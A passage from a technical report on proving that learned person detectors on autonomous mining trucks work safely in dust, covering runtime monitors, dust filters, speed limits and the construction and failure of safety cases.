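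The second channel also raises false alarms. If either channel can stop the truck and each raises ten false alarms a day, the truck could make up to twenty unnecessary stops a day. Requiring both channels to detect a person before the truck stops would remove most of these stops, but the truck would then miss nearly 2% of people, nearly twice as many as with one channel.

### Using radio positions instead of detection

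Hitachi's haulage system has safeguards that are independent of on-board obstacle detection. *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020) divides the system's safeguards into four layers: site rules and training, physical barriers and signs, control functions, and safety functions. On-board obstacle detection is a control function. The truck stops when it detects an obstacle, but the design must keep the risk acceptable even if detection fails.

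Two safety functions protect people while the truck drives itself. Every staffed vehicle broadcasts its position over a dedicated radio link, and the truck limits its speed when one is close. The lower speed gives the driver more time to get out of the way and makes a collision less severe, since halving the truck's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Each staffed vehicle also has a switch that makes the truck brake.

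Ishimoto and Hamada chose this separation because they could evaluate the small safety system deterministically and leave it unchanged when the main software changed. Mining companies' safety managers and state regulators in Australia accepted the approach for a trial at the Meandu coal mine, and commercial use followed at Maules Creek. This is good evidence that a driverless system can be approved without counting its detector as a safeguard, though Ishimoto and Hamada give no accident or failure rates.

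The radio link gives people on foot much less protection. A surveyor without a transmitter does not trigger the speed limit, so the remaining safeguards are the site rules, the barriers and somebody else pressing the stop switch. In thick dust, other people may not see the danger in time to press it.

A transmitter that stops sending is also dangerous. In *Arguing Operational Safety for Mixed Traffic in Underground Mining*, Castellanos Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues describe a safety system that collects vehicle positions from sensors in the tunnel and stops any driverless machine that is too close to a staffed one. The machines send the system a regular "heartbeat" signal, so it can detect a lost connection. The researchers assign the stop command Performance Level d, because a collision could kill and would be hard to avoid, although staffed vehicles enter only a few times during operation.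 A heartbeat does not help with a vehicle that the system has no record of, or one that somebody has switched off, like the light vehicles in the Western Australian incident of December 2019.

### Monitors that run while the truck is driving

A runtime monitor checks whether the truck is still in conditions where its detector works. If it is not, the monitor can make the truck slow down or stop before it reaches a person, although the monitor cannot find someone the detector has missed.

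**Visibility.** *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) estimates visibility from the lidar echoes that a fog filter would discard. The light returned by nearby fog weakens with distance, and it weakens faster in thicker fog. A neural network first labels the fog points. The software then plots the logarithm of their brightness against their distance from the sensor, from 0.5 to 3 metres. Half the downward slope is the extinction coefficient σ, and dividing 3.912 by σ gives the estimated visibility in metres.

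Lee tested the method by driving towards a parked car in six fog scenarios and recording the distance at which a learned detector first reported the car, which ranged from 27 to 47 metres. A formula that combined four measurements, including the estimated range and the number of fog points, predicted this distance with an average error of 2 metres. The estimated range alone barely beat a baseline that used no lidar data. The main result therefore depends on the formula, which was fitted to six fog scenarios and one kind of target and would need refitting for people in dust.

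Some of the errors make the range look longer than it is, which is dangerous. When Lee added artificial fog to clear recordings, the method recovered about 11% too little of it. The constant 3.912 belongs to the 2% contrast convention, but Lee attributes it to the 5% convention, whose constant is about 3.0. With σ at 0.21, 3.912 gives a range of 19 metres, while 3.0 gives 14 metres.

The larger problem for a haul truck is that the method samples only the first 3 metres of air. If the truck is in clean air and a plume hangs over the road 40 metres ahead, the estimate will not reflect the plume until the truck drives into it. A mine could add a direct check by placing dark posts at known positions beside the road. The posts must be no more reflective than dirty overalls. If the lidar does not detect a post 70 metres away, the truck should operate as if the lidar cannot detect a person there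 either.

**Dirt on the sensor.** A splash of mud that blocks 5 degrees of a camera's view hides a strip about 6 metres wide 68 metres away. A monitor can detect dirt by looking for parts of the image that stay the same while the truck moves, or for directions from which the lidar no longer receives echoes. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* recommends checking data quality, such as image exposure, before any detector processes the data. It presents this as a design principle and gives no error rates for a mine. A check on the whole image can pass a picture that is badly exposed only where a person is standing. A thin, even film of dust is harder to identify than a splash because it dims everything equally and looks like haze.

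Some monitors detect unfamiliar input by comparing the network's internal response to a scene with its responses to the training scenes, and raise a warning when the difference is large. Fraunhofer IESE describes a related check, in which the software predicts what the sensors should detect and treats a wrong prediction as a "surprise". For example, if the map contains a berm that the lidar no longer detects, something has probably gone wrong. A lasting surprise should trigger a manoeuvre that brings the machine to a safe state.

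However, the monitor flags unfamiliar inputs, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. It may flag a repainted loader that the detector handles well, but miss a haze that was common in the training data, even if the detector fails to see people in it. It also does not flag a person who has never appeared in the data, because the software predicts an empty road.

**Uncertain or inconsistent detections.** Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, put a monitor on the output of YOLOv4, a learned detector, in a car simulator. The rule required the detector to give any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these. In one of the failures it caught, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for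 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because it had been tracking that person.

The monitor missed two of the 31 failures in the sample. In both, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Because the sample is small, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario. At that rate, a truck that met 100 such scenarios in a shift would make three or four unnecessary stops.

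The more serious limitation for a mine is that the monitor depends on earlier detections. It can catch a person who disappears from the detector's output, but not one whom dust has hidden from the start. Uncertainty scores have the same limitation because they usually cover only objects the detector has reported.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) partly fills this gap for a self-parking car. It uses a Bayesian network to combine uncertainty about the detector with measured light, rain and fog. The resulting confidence score can fall in bad weather even when the detector reports nothing. The score depends on accurate weather measurements and on the probabilities in the network. The thickest fog class covers every visibility below 60 metres, which would be too broad for a mine.

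### Dust filters can delete people

Unlike monitors, which make a truck more cautious, a dust filter usually makes it less cautious. Filters separate dust from solid objects by using the fact that dust echoes tend to be dim, scattered and short-lived. Otsuki and colleagues say that comparing each point with its neighbours or with earlier sweeps can be too slow for live use, and they rely on brightness instead.

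Their software marks dim points but keeps them until it has estimated where the ground is, because removing them earlier would destabilise that estimate. It then deletes the marked points above the ground, including any points from a person that dust has dimmed, and passes the rest to the object detector.

A dust classifier is a model trained to distinguish dust from solid objects. Halder (2021), in *Automated Object Detection In A Dusty Environment*, a patent application from the company SafeAI, proposes a library of them for different materials, regions and driving directions. The truck selects a classifier for its surroundings and checks it against a separate object classifier:

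| Dust classifier | Object classifier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Low certainty | Only dust |
| Dust | Any other output | Object classifier's output |
| Not dust, or ambiguous | Any output | Object classifier's output |

The rule is meant to prevent unnecessary stops, and it is sensible when a cloud weakly resembles a truck, but it can also dismiss a person standing in dust. The dust classifier correctly reports dust, the person's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the final result is "only dust". This can happen even when both classifiers are working as designed. The system can also fail if someone selects the wrong classifier, perhaps by leaving the setting on the previous pit.

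Detecting dust does not show that no person is present, so a filter should not treat a dusty area as clear. A safer design lets the truck drive through the dust but treats the space inside and behind the cloud as unknown, and limits the truck's speed according to what its remaining sensors can detect.

A radar can help the truck decide when to ignore a cloud, provided the builder does not also count it as an independent backup to the detector. Suppose the truck ignores a cloud only after the radar detects nothing on the road. If the radar misses a person in that cloud, the truck will ignore the person too. The risk of missing the person is then the radar's 1% miss rate, and the builder can't multiply it by the detector's miss rate to get a lower figure. Testers should also replay recorded encounters with the cloud filter on and off, and examine every case in which a person is detected only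 when it is off.

### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

A truck can remain safe in dust if it slows until its stopping distance fits within its proven detection range, meaning the distance at which tests in similar dust have shown that it detects people often enough. For proven range R, total delay t, deceleration a and safety margin m, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2a(R − m)) − at

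The table assumes a delay of 1.5 seconds, a margin of 10 metres and braking at 1.5 m/s² on level ground.

| Proven detection range | Top speed on the level | Top speed on a 10% downhill slope |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 40 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 50 m | 32 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 30 m | 21 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 20 m | 13 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 10 m | Stop | Stop |

The truck has to slow before it enters a plume, so it should treat the plume's near edge as the end of its proven range unless another sensor can detect people inside. When the reading returns to normal, the truck should wait a few seconds before speeding up, because a clear gap in a plume is weak evidence that the next 50 metres are clear.

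Mines with human drivers do not always match speed to detection range. According to *Improving underground mobile mechanised mining productivity with safety in mind* (2026), a truck at 20 km/h needs a detection range of at least 80 metres, counting the time the driver takes to recognise a hazard and react. Many older systems provide 50 metres. In data from one mine, more than 40% of empty trips were too fast for a 50-metre range around corners. The study recommends vehicle-to-vehicle radio, which has a range well over 80 metres but protects only those who carry it.

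Stopping is the obvious response when the detector's proven range falls too low or a monitor fails. ISO's standard for driverless mining machines covers a remote stop and an "all-stop" for the whole system. Stopping can also be risky, because a truck can slide when it brakes hard, and a truck stopped in a dust cloud is an obstacle for the next vehicle.

A stopped truck can request help from a remote operator, who can consult other cameras, call people by radio and decide whether the truck may continue. But if the only picture comes from the truck's own camera, the same dust obscures the operator's view. Requests can also arrive too often for one operator to handle. If one person supervises 100 trucks and each requests help 20 times in a 12-hour shift, a request arrives every 22 seconds on average.

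Remote supervision is an even weaker way to catch a missed detection while the machine is moving. When the bulldozer hit the excavator at Wilpinjong, the supervisor's main screen showed four camera views of a different machine, and a small side panel showed two views of each of the others. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that the display contained the information but did not present it in a way that helped the supervisor keep track.

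### Watering the road and closing it

Watering haul roads removes dust at the source, which helps the detector and every other optical sensor, but it also makes the road slippery. Wet roads accounted for 27% of the autonomous truck incidents in an analysis of the Jimblebar mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite. Drivers had adjusted to wet patches and warned one another about them. The driverless trucks could not detect the patches and depended on traction control and on people setting up speed zones. If water reduces deceleration under braking from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s², a truck at 40 km/h needs about 88 metres of detection range instead of 68.

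Water carts can also bring people into the trucks' path. Both carts in the 2014 and 2016 collisions at Western Australian mines had drivers. A mine that waters more often to control dust should therefore count the extra encounters between carts and trucks, or use driverless carts.

Keeping people out of the autonomous zone is the strongest safeguard for a weak detector because it works in any dust. Barriers can enforce this underground, but Ishimoto and Hamada consider physical isolation difficult at surface mines because staffed vehicles can be in the same area at any time. The NSW Resources Regulator lists inspections, repairs, road maintenance and operator changeovers among the reasons people still enter autonomous zones.

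Closing a zone can also fail. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that people have started automated equipment at one face of an isolated area while others were at another face. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks entered areas that staff thought they had closed, because somebody in a light vehicle had forgotten to lock the area in the control system or had not pressed the button properly. A locked gate that cuts power to the loaders is better evidence of separation than a rule that relies on someone pressing a button.

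### What false alarms and closed roads cost

If the nearly 200 dust stops a day that Caterpillar reports all happened on one truck and each took a minute, the truck would lose more than three hours a day. If it instead drove through 200 plumes, each 200 metres long, at 21 km/h rather than 40, it would lose about 54 minutes, ignoring braking and accelerating. Slowing down is therefore often a better response to dust than stopping or deleting the dust from the data.

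False alarms also affect safety by changing how operators behave. Epiroc, an equipment manufacturer, warns that they frustrate operators and can lead to "dangerous workarounds" that bypass a collision avoidance system. Epiroc gives no count of such cases, but the December 2019 incident in Western Australia provides related evidence. The regulator listed as a contributing factor that earlier communication problems might have desensitised the operators to hazards. A mine should log every override and treat a rising number as both a fault in the safeguard and a disciplinary matter.

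Full separation also reduces production. In the tunnel that Castellanos Ardila and colleagues describe, driverless machines must be parked at their gates or outside whenever a staffed vehicle enters. Crossing a 5-kilometre tunnel at 30 km/h takes ten minutes, so twelve staffed crossings a day could stop the driverless fleet for two hours. At Northparkes, closing off the loaders' area also blocked routes that other crews needed. Mixed traffic is meant to avoid these losses, so a mine that responds to every doubt about detection with a longer closure loses much of the benefit.

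### Should the detector get any credit?

Hitachi's design does not count on-board detection as a safety function, and the Global Mining Guidelines Group took a similar position on learned software. There is a strong case for this where barriers and radio positioning cover everyone. The mine can assess those safeguards with existing standards, and can improve the detector, which provides extra protection, without invalidating the assessment.

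Supporters of mixed traffic say the approach is too restrictive. Fraunhofer IESE argues that worst-case assumptions limit a machine all the time to guard against rare events, and recommends adjusting safety limits to the actual situation. At RWTH Aachen, Ede and colleagues are developing a safety control system for mixed traffic that relies heavily on perception sensors. But they are still testing how mine conditions affect those sensors, so their project is better evidence that credited detection is needed than that the credit should be granted now.

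Mixed traffic does not always need a credited detector. Radio positions can keep driverless trucks away from staffed vehicles, and the system that Castellanos Ardila and colleagues describe uses them for its safety stop. OpenAutonomy reports that in April 2023, after months of engineering and validation, the Esperanza Sur pit at Centinela in Chile became the first site where staffed and driverless trucks unloaded together at crusher dumps. This question matters most for people who carry no working transmitter. If they can reach the road, and the barriers and rules do not reduce the risk enough, a sensor on the truck has to provide the remaining risk reduction.

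The learned detector can share that role with another sensor, such as radar, and the safety argument need not rely heavily on the detector. Suppose a gate cuts a mine's encounters with people from 600 to 6 a year, and the mine accepts one collision in 1,000 years. At most 1 encounter in 6,000 can then end in a collision. If the radar misses 1% of people and the safety argument assumes that the detector catches none of them, low speed and people's own reactions must prevent 59 of every 60 collisions that would otherwise happen. If the detector catches 90% of the people whom the radar misses, low speed and people's reactions need to prevent only 5 in 6.

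About 30 independent encounters without a miss would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is at least 90%. A claim of 99.9% would need about 3,000. But the 30 must be encounters that the radar missed, such as a person lying beside a parked pickup, and the test must include the dust in which the mine wants to rely on the detector. In thicker dust, the mine must assume the detector gives no protection, and the truck has to slow to a speed that the mine can justify with the radar and the gate alone.

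## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case, and how can that case fail?

A mine that wants to claim that a detector has a 90% detection rate in a certain thickness of dust needs a safety case that connects brake tests, visibility logs, test encounters and gate records. Many engineers draw the safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which claims lead down through steps of reasoning to evidence, with assumptions attached at the side. A small hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

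### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers the part of the safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a driverless car's stop-sign detector. Each stage of AMLAS has a template argument, which the team fills in with its own documents.

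| Stage | What the team produces | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the component and its surroundings, and the safety requirements it must meet | Detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, place it to within 1.2 m, and report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Targets that developers can measure, and a check that they match the safety requirements | Mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness |
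| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a log of how the team made them | German road images without the signs that Britain lacks, plus artificial rain |
| 4. Learning | A trained model, test results and a log of design decisions | The candidate network with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept away from the developers | Fog thickened until mAP falls below 0.90 |
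| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, tests on the vehicle's computer and a monitoring plan | Verification repeated after compressing the network to fit that computer |

Scoping starts with the acceptable level of harm, which the team sets as a number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs on those miles gives the acceptable share of missed signs. The camera's frame rate and the decision software then determine the share of frames in which the detector must find a sign, while the vehicle's speed and braking determine the distance at which it must do so. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for these steps, so readers can't check whether the requirements of 95% of frames and 80 metres follow from them.

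The second stage has a clearer problem: a detector can meet its target and still break the first-stage limit on missed signs. If every sign in a test is within 80 metres, a detector that finds 90% of them and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90. That meets the second-stage target, but the detector misses 10% of the signs, twice as many as the first stage allows. Paterson and colleagues require the team to justify the 0.90 threshold against all the safety requirements, but their example does not do this, and the threshold would fail that check.

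The fog test has a similar gap. The second stage grades fog as none, low, medium or high, while the fifth uses a haze strength, and the network passes at strengths up to 0.5. Neither scale converts to metres of visibility. The stated aim is to spot signs in fog as well as a highly competent human driver would, but the example includes no human results. A mine that copies this stage should measure fog by transmittance instead.

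For some networks, the team can prove mathematically that no haze below a given strength changes the network's output for any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images and the haze formula used in the proof, and the technique does not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses.

### What the road and factory standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies it to the same stop-sign detector. Hawkins also helped create AMLAS, so the close match between the two methods is not independent support for either.

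The most useful addition for a mine in ISO/PAS 8800 is that developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle where the AI fails its requirements or meets them only in some conditions. That team can add a safeguard or restrict the vehicle to operating below a certain level of fog. If a mining detector fails when visibility drops below 60 metres, for example, its builder would have to tell whoever sets the truck's speed limits. The specification also requires pass/fail criteria for every test case and a safety analysis of the data set.

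Hawkins's example shows how easily a team can meet a data requirement without collecting the data it lacks. One requirement calls for an equal number of samples of each road sign. Some wildlife warning signs were rare, so the example merges them into one class, which balances the data set but leaves each sign as rare as before. A mine could balance its data the same way by merging "kneeling person" with "standing person", and still have hardly any examples of people kneeling. The BSI example covers only some of the specification's requirements and goes through the process once, whereas Hawkins expects a real project to repeat it many times.

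Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, used the ISO/PAS 8800 process for a factory system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They chose a road-vehicle document because they found no consolidated standard for safety-related machine learning outside automated driving. Their detector had difficulty detecting people who were partly hidden, bending to tie a shoe or wearing unusual clothing, so they added a conventional motion detector as a fallback. It responds to anything that moves in front of three ceiling cameras, which means it can detect someone crouching to work but not someone who has collapsed and lies still. A truck could not use this fallback while driving, because its own movement makes the whole image move.

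UL 4600, an American standard, provides criteria for judging a safety case. It requires some specific items, such as a hazard log, but does not prescribe a design process. The first edition appeared in 2020, and according to UL (2023) the third added driverless road trucks. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard's scope includes mining, but UL expects later standards to adapt it to particular products. Without such a standard for mining, a builder can use UL 4600 to check that a case addresses the right topics, but not to find out how many people a detector is allowed to miss.

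### What mining and construction companies have published

The Global Mining Guidelines Group (GMG) lists what a mining safety case should demonstrate, including that the team has confirmed every assumption and controlled the risk from every unresolved issue. However, the list includes nothing specific to a learned detector, such as its training data or miss rate. GMG suggests up to three versions of the safety case: one after the team defines the requirements, one after the initial design, and one just before the system enters service. An early version can still influence the design. GMG's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* offers further guidance to supplement standards and company policies.

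Castellanos Ardila and colleagues have published part of a real safety argument for mixed traffic in an underground mine. They develop the branch about the radio-position stop in detail. They mark the branch about each machine's own collision avoidance as undeveloped, with a hollow diamond, because they expect the manufacturer to supply it. This is reasonable, since the manufacturer knows its detector best, but it leaves the published argument without the branch that a learned detector would need. They add that letting people on foot into the tunnel would require a new analysis, and that the field has few examples to follow.

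SafeAI, a Californian company that converts existing trucks to drive themselves, described its safety procedure in a 2024 conference paper, *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*. The paper, by Brosque and Halder, applies the procedure to one haul truck at the company's test quarry. The procedure begins with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that become dangerous if the control system omits or mistimes them. One such failure is not stopping for an obstacle. The paper lists "perception did not identify the obstacle" as a possible cause, and therefore requires the perception system to identify equipment on the path between 80 and 40 metres away.

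That requirement restates the cause but sets no limit on how often perception may fail, and Brosque and Halder publish no miss rate. The quarry's stated operating conditions also avoid the hardest cases. The truck works only from 8 am to 5 pm, and nobody may be in its path while it drives itself. It may work in rain whenever staffed vehicles may, and the paper gives no limit for dust.

The truck must also start a normal stop when it comes within 20 metres of an obstacle in a work zone. At the site limit of 15 mph (24 km/h), a truck with a 1.5-second delay and braking at 1.5 m/s² would need about 25 metres to stop. SafeAI's truck may brake harder or drive more slowly in those zones, but the paper contains no calculation to support the 20-metre threshold.

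No company appears to have published a full safety case for a learned detector used in a mine. The nearest equivalent is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. That system is a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator.

### A constructed case for a truck in dust at night

The mine, truck and test results in this example are invented. The mine wants its trucks to drive at 40 km/h in dust, which requires detecting a person 68 metres ahead. In early trials, the truck reliably detects a dummy in dark overalls only out to about 55 metres, so the team lowers the speed and writes this claim:

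*On level haul roads at night, with visibility of 100 metres or more, a truck travelling at up to 32 km/h confirms a standing person on its path at least 50 metres ahead in at least 99% of encounters, and then stops in time.*

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping:** 50 m is enough, with a 10 m margin | Brake tests with a loaded truck on dry and watered roads | The total delay never exceeds 1.5 s | A stop from 32 km/h takes more than 40 m |
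| **Dust limit:** the truck slows before it enters thicker dust | Visibility logs and tests of the dust monitor | The readings describe the air ahead of the truck | A truck enters a plume with 60 m visibility at full speed |
| **Signal:** enough signal returns from a person 50 m away | Raw sensor data from a dummy in dark, dirty overalls, with 22% of light getting through | Sensor windows stay as clean as in the test | A worker's overalls return fewer points than the dummy's |
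| **Detection:** the detector confirms the person by 50 m in 99% of encounters | 300 staged encounters, each in a separate cloud near the dust limit, with no misses | The encounters are independent | The detector misses once, or confirms volunteers later than the dummy |
| **Test data:** developers never used the test encounters | Access records and a search for near-identical frames | The builder has declared all its training data | A test recording turns up in the training set |
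| **Installed software:** the truck runs the tested version | A file comparison, and recordings replayed on the truck's computer | Nobody changes settings on site | The truck's dust filter deletes more points than the tested one |
| **Braking:** a confirmed detection makes the truck brake | Performance Level assessment and tests from detector to brakes | No other function can cancel the command | The route planner releases the brakes during a stop |

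The last column uses the idea of a "defeater", a finding or argument that would undermine a claim, as described in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their method, which they developed from ordinary safety cases, requires the team to search for defeaters as systematically as it collects evidence.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of step in an Assurance 2.0 argument. The riskiest in this case is substitution, which replaces a claim with another that is easier to support. The mine needs evidence that the truck detects people, but the 300 encounters show whether it detects a dummy. To justify the substitution, the argument needs a side claim that the dummy is at least as hard to detect as a worker. The stop-sign example similarly substitutes artificial haze for fog and mAP for the share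 of frames with a detection.

Suppose a reviewer points out that none of the 300 encounters included oncoming headlights. The team can defeat the objection by running another 300 encounters with headlights, provided the detector misses nothing. It can mitigate the problem by making trucks slow down whenever another vehicle approaches. Or it can record the objection as a residual doubt and ask the mine to accept it. If a doubt is significant and the team can neither remove nor mitigate it, the case has failed, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

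That paper is about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and at this point it assumes that the remaining doubt is minor so that the demonstration can continue. A mine operator can't assume that doubt about headlights is minor if its trucks pass each other every few minutes.

All seven sub-claims have to be true, so small doubts add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each one, confidence that all seven are true could be as low as 65%. The developers of Assurance 2.0 argue in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. A mine manager therefore also needs to know the weakest sub-claim, which here is probably detection.

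The claim also does not cover anyone kneeling, lying on the road or standing on a downhill ramp, so the mine has to protect those people in another way.

### Arguments written to confirm a conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they can select evidence and assumptions that favour approval. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) records the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write adequately or review well. *Assurance 2.0* accepts that confirmation bias is a natural risk. Good external reviewers help, but they usually look at the case only occasionally and mostly towards the end, when the builder has already bought the sensors and recorded most of the data.

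Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is a countercase, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. In the constructed example, a second team would argue that a truck obeying all its limits will still hit somebody. This team would look for ways to cause a collision rather than check each row of the table. It might park a vehicle with its headlights on behind the dummy, stand the dummy against a berm of the same brightness, or splash mud on one side of the lidar. A countercase is most convincing when the team can choose and run tests on the truck, because a team that has only the builder's documents can find gaps in the reasoning but few new failures.

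A list of defeaters does not show how thoroughly a team searched for them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* includes "personal bias has affected the case" among its standard defeaters, but a biased author can mark that one as resolved too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes scoring a case by the share of identified defeaters that have been resolved. A team that lists eight easy defeaters and resolves them all scores 8 out of 8, while a more thorough team might score 18 out of 20. The second case may well deserve more trust if its two unresolved defeaters are minor, so the score is a poor basis for comparing cases.

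Independent review under UL 4600 only partly addresses the problem. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the independent assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. People within the development team do the detailed technical assessment themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that the stop-sign case links every requirement to a test without noticing that an mAP of 0.90 permits too many misses. For a detector that protects people on foot, the mine should also pay for a technical review by people who did not build it.

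### Plentiful evidence that is beside the point

When a safety case contains many test reports, a missing one is easy to overlook. Brosque and Halder's verification includes coding rules, manual code reviews, thousands of hours of simulation and a strict form of code coverage. These are good checks on conventional software, but code coverage hardly tests a neural network, and the simulation provides little evidence about performance in a mine's dust unless someone has compared the simulated dust with real dust.

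Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures to estimate how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. A simple one compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Suppose one detector misses 0.1% of people and another misses 2%, twice the limit in the constructed case. Both would pass the code coverage check, so passing it doesn't help distinguish them. The first has a 74% chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss and the second has a 0.2% chance, so that result is about 320 times as likely from the first.

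For most evidence, these probabilities are judgements, and a builder can inflate them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also leaves practitioners to decide how strong the support must be. The comparison is still useful without exact numbers, because it identifies reports that would look the same for a dangerous detector, and these can be moved to an appendix.

### From a model's score to a collision

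Even relevant test results can be misleading if the link between a model's score and harm is wrong. Kurzidem and colleagues tested their factory detector on deliberately difficult images, and it missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%. They aimed for Performance Level b, for which they set a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that, if frames were statistically independent, the chance of missing a person in nine consecutive frames would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and concluded that combining nine frames would then meet the goal.

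The comparison mixes units, because 10⁻⁵ is a rate per hour and 4 × 10⁻⁶ is a probability per group of nine frames. At ten frames a second, an hour with somebody in view contains 4,000 such groups. Even if misses in different frames were independent, the detector would miss a whole group about 0.016 times an hour, or about 1,600 times the limit. Many of those misses would be harmless because the arm would not be about to hit the person, but the calculation has to include how often it would be.

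The assumption that frames are independent also fails, because a person tying a shoe stays bent over for far longer than nine frames, as Kurzidem and colleagues' list of difficult poses suggests. They present the figure as one step in an unfinished process. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics for machine learning as an open question.

The constructed case avoids most of this problem by counting whole encounters at the required distance, so nobody has to convert a per-frame score into a collision rate. This requires 300 staged encounters for each condition, and the mine still has to multiply the 1% miss rate by its own encounter rate.

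### Retraining, new sensors and new pits

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases suit systems with stable designs and known ways of failing, and that updates to an AI model undermine such cases. Its main concern is generative AI, where another company may change the model without notice. A mine's problem is easier because it can refuse updates to a frozen detector. But the mine will want some updates, and its roads, dust and vehicles change even if the software doesn't.

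A well-structured case helps here because each piece of evidence belongs to a particular sub-claim, so a change reopens some sub-claims and leaves others alone. For the constructed case, the mine might agree these rules in advance:

| Change | Sub-claims to reopen | Evidence the mine can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, same sensors | Detection, test data, installed software | Brake tests, visibility logs, raw sensor data |
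| New lidar model or mounting position | Dust limit, signal, detection, test data, installed software | Brake tests |
| Move to a pit with steeper roads and darker dust | Stopping, dust limit, signal, detection | File comparison, tests from detector to brakes |

After retraining, engineers can replay the 300 recorded encounters through the new version. This is a fair test as long as the truck's speed in those recordings did not depend on what the old detector reported. But developers learn a little about the test set from each replay, and after several versions they may be tuning the detector to it. Staging 300 new encounters at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or about three nights, if the testers can raise a fresh dust cloud every time. A mine could do that once or twice a year but hardly every month, so it has good reason to limit the number of retrained versions it accepts. If the mine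 installs a new lidar, it can't use the old recordings as evidence of detection and has to stage the encounters again.

GMG's white paper recommends running verification tests after every software upgrade, updating the safety documents with the results and having a procedure for returning to the previous version. AMLAS repeats its deployment stage for every update. Neither exempts small changes, which is sensible for a learned detector because a slight change to a dust filter's threshold can remove a person from the data.

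Keeping a safety case up to date takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues point out that teams still build AMLAS and Assurance 2.0 cases largely by hand, which is slow and leads to inconsistencies when a system changes quickly. They also criticise AMLAS for focusing on development, although it includes a monitoring plan.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements while it works, and switches to another component or mode if it falls short. Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements themselves wrong. In one AMLAS project, after an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into clinical use, staff found that it could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revisit its original hazard analysis, which had missed this hazard.

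A mine can attach a trigger to each assumption in its safety case. It might reopen the detection sub-claim whenever a truck first confirms a person less than 50 metres away with nothing blocking the view, and the stopping sub-claim whenever a truck slides. A person the truck never detects won't set off the first trigger, so the mine also needs to repeat some staged encounters every season. While a sub-claim is open, the trucks should drive no faster in dust than the mine could justify without that sub-claim.
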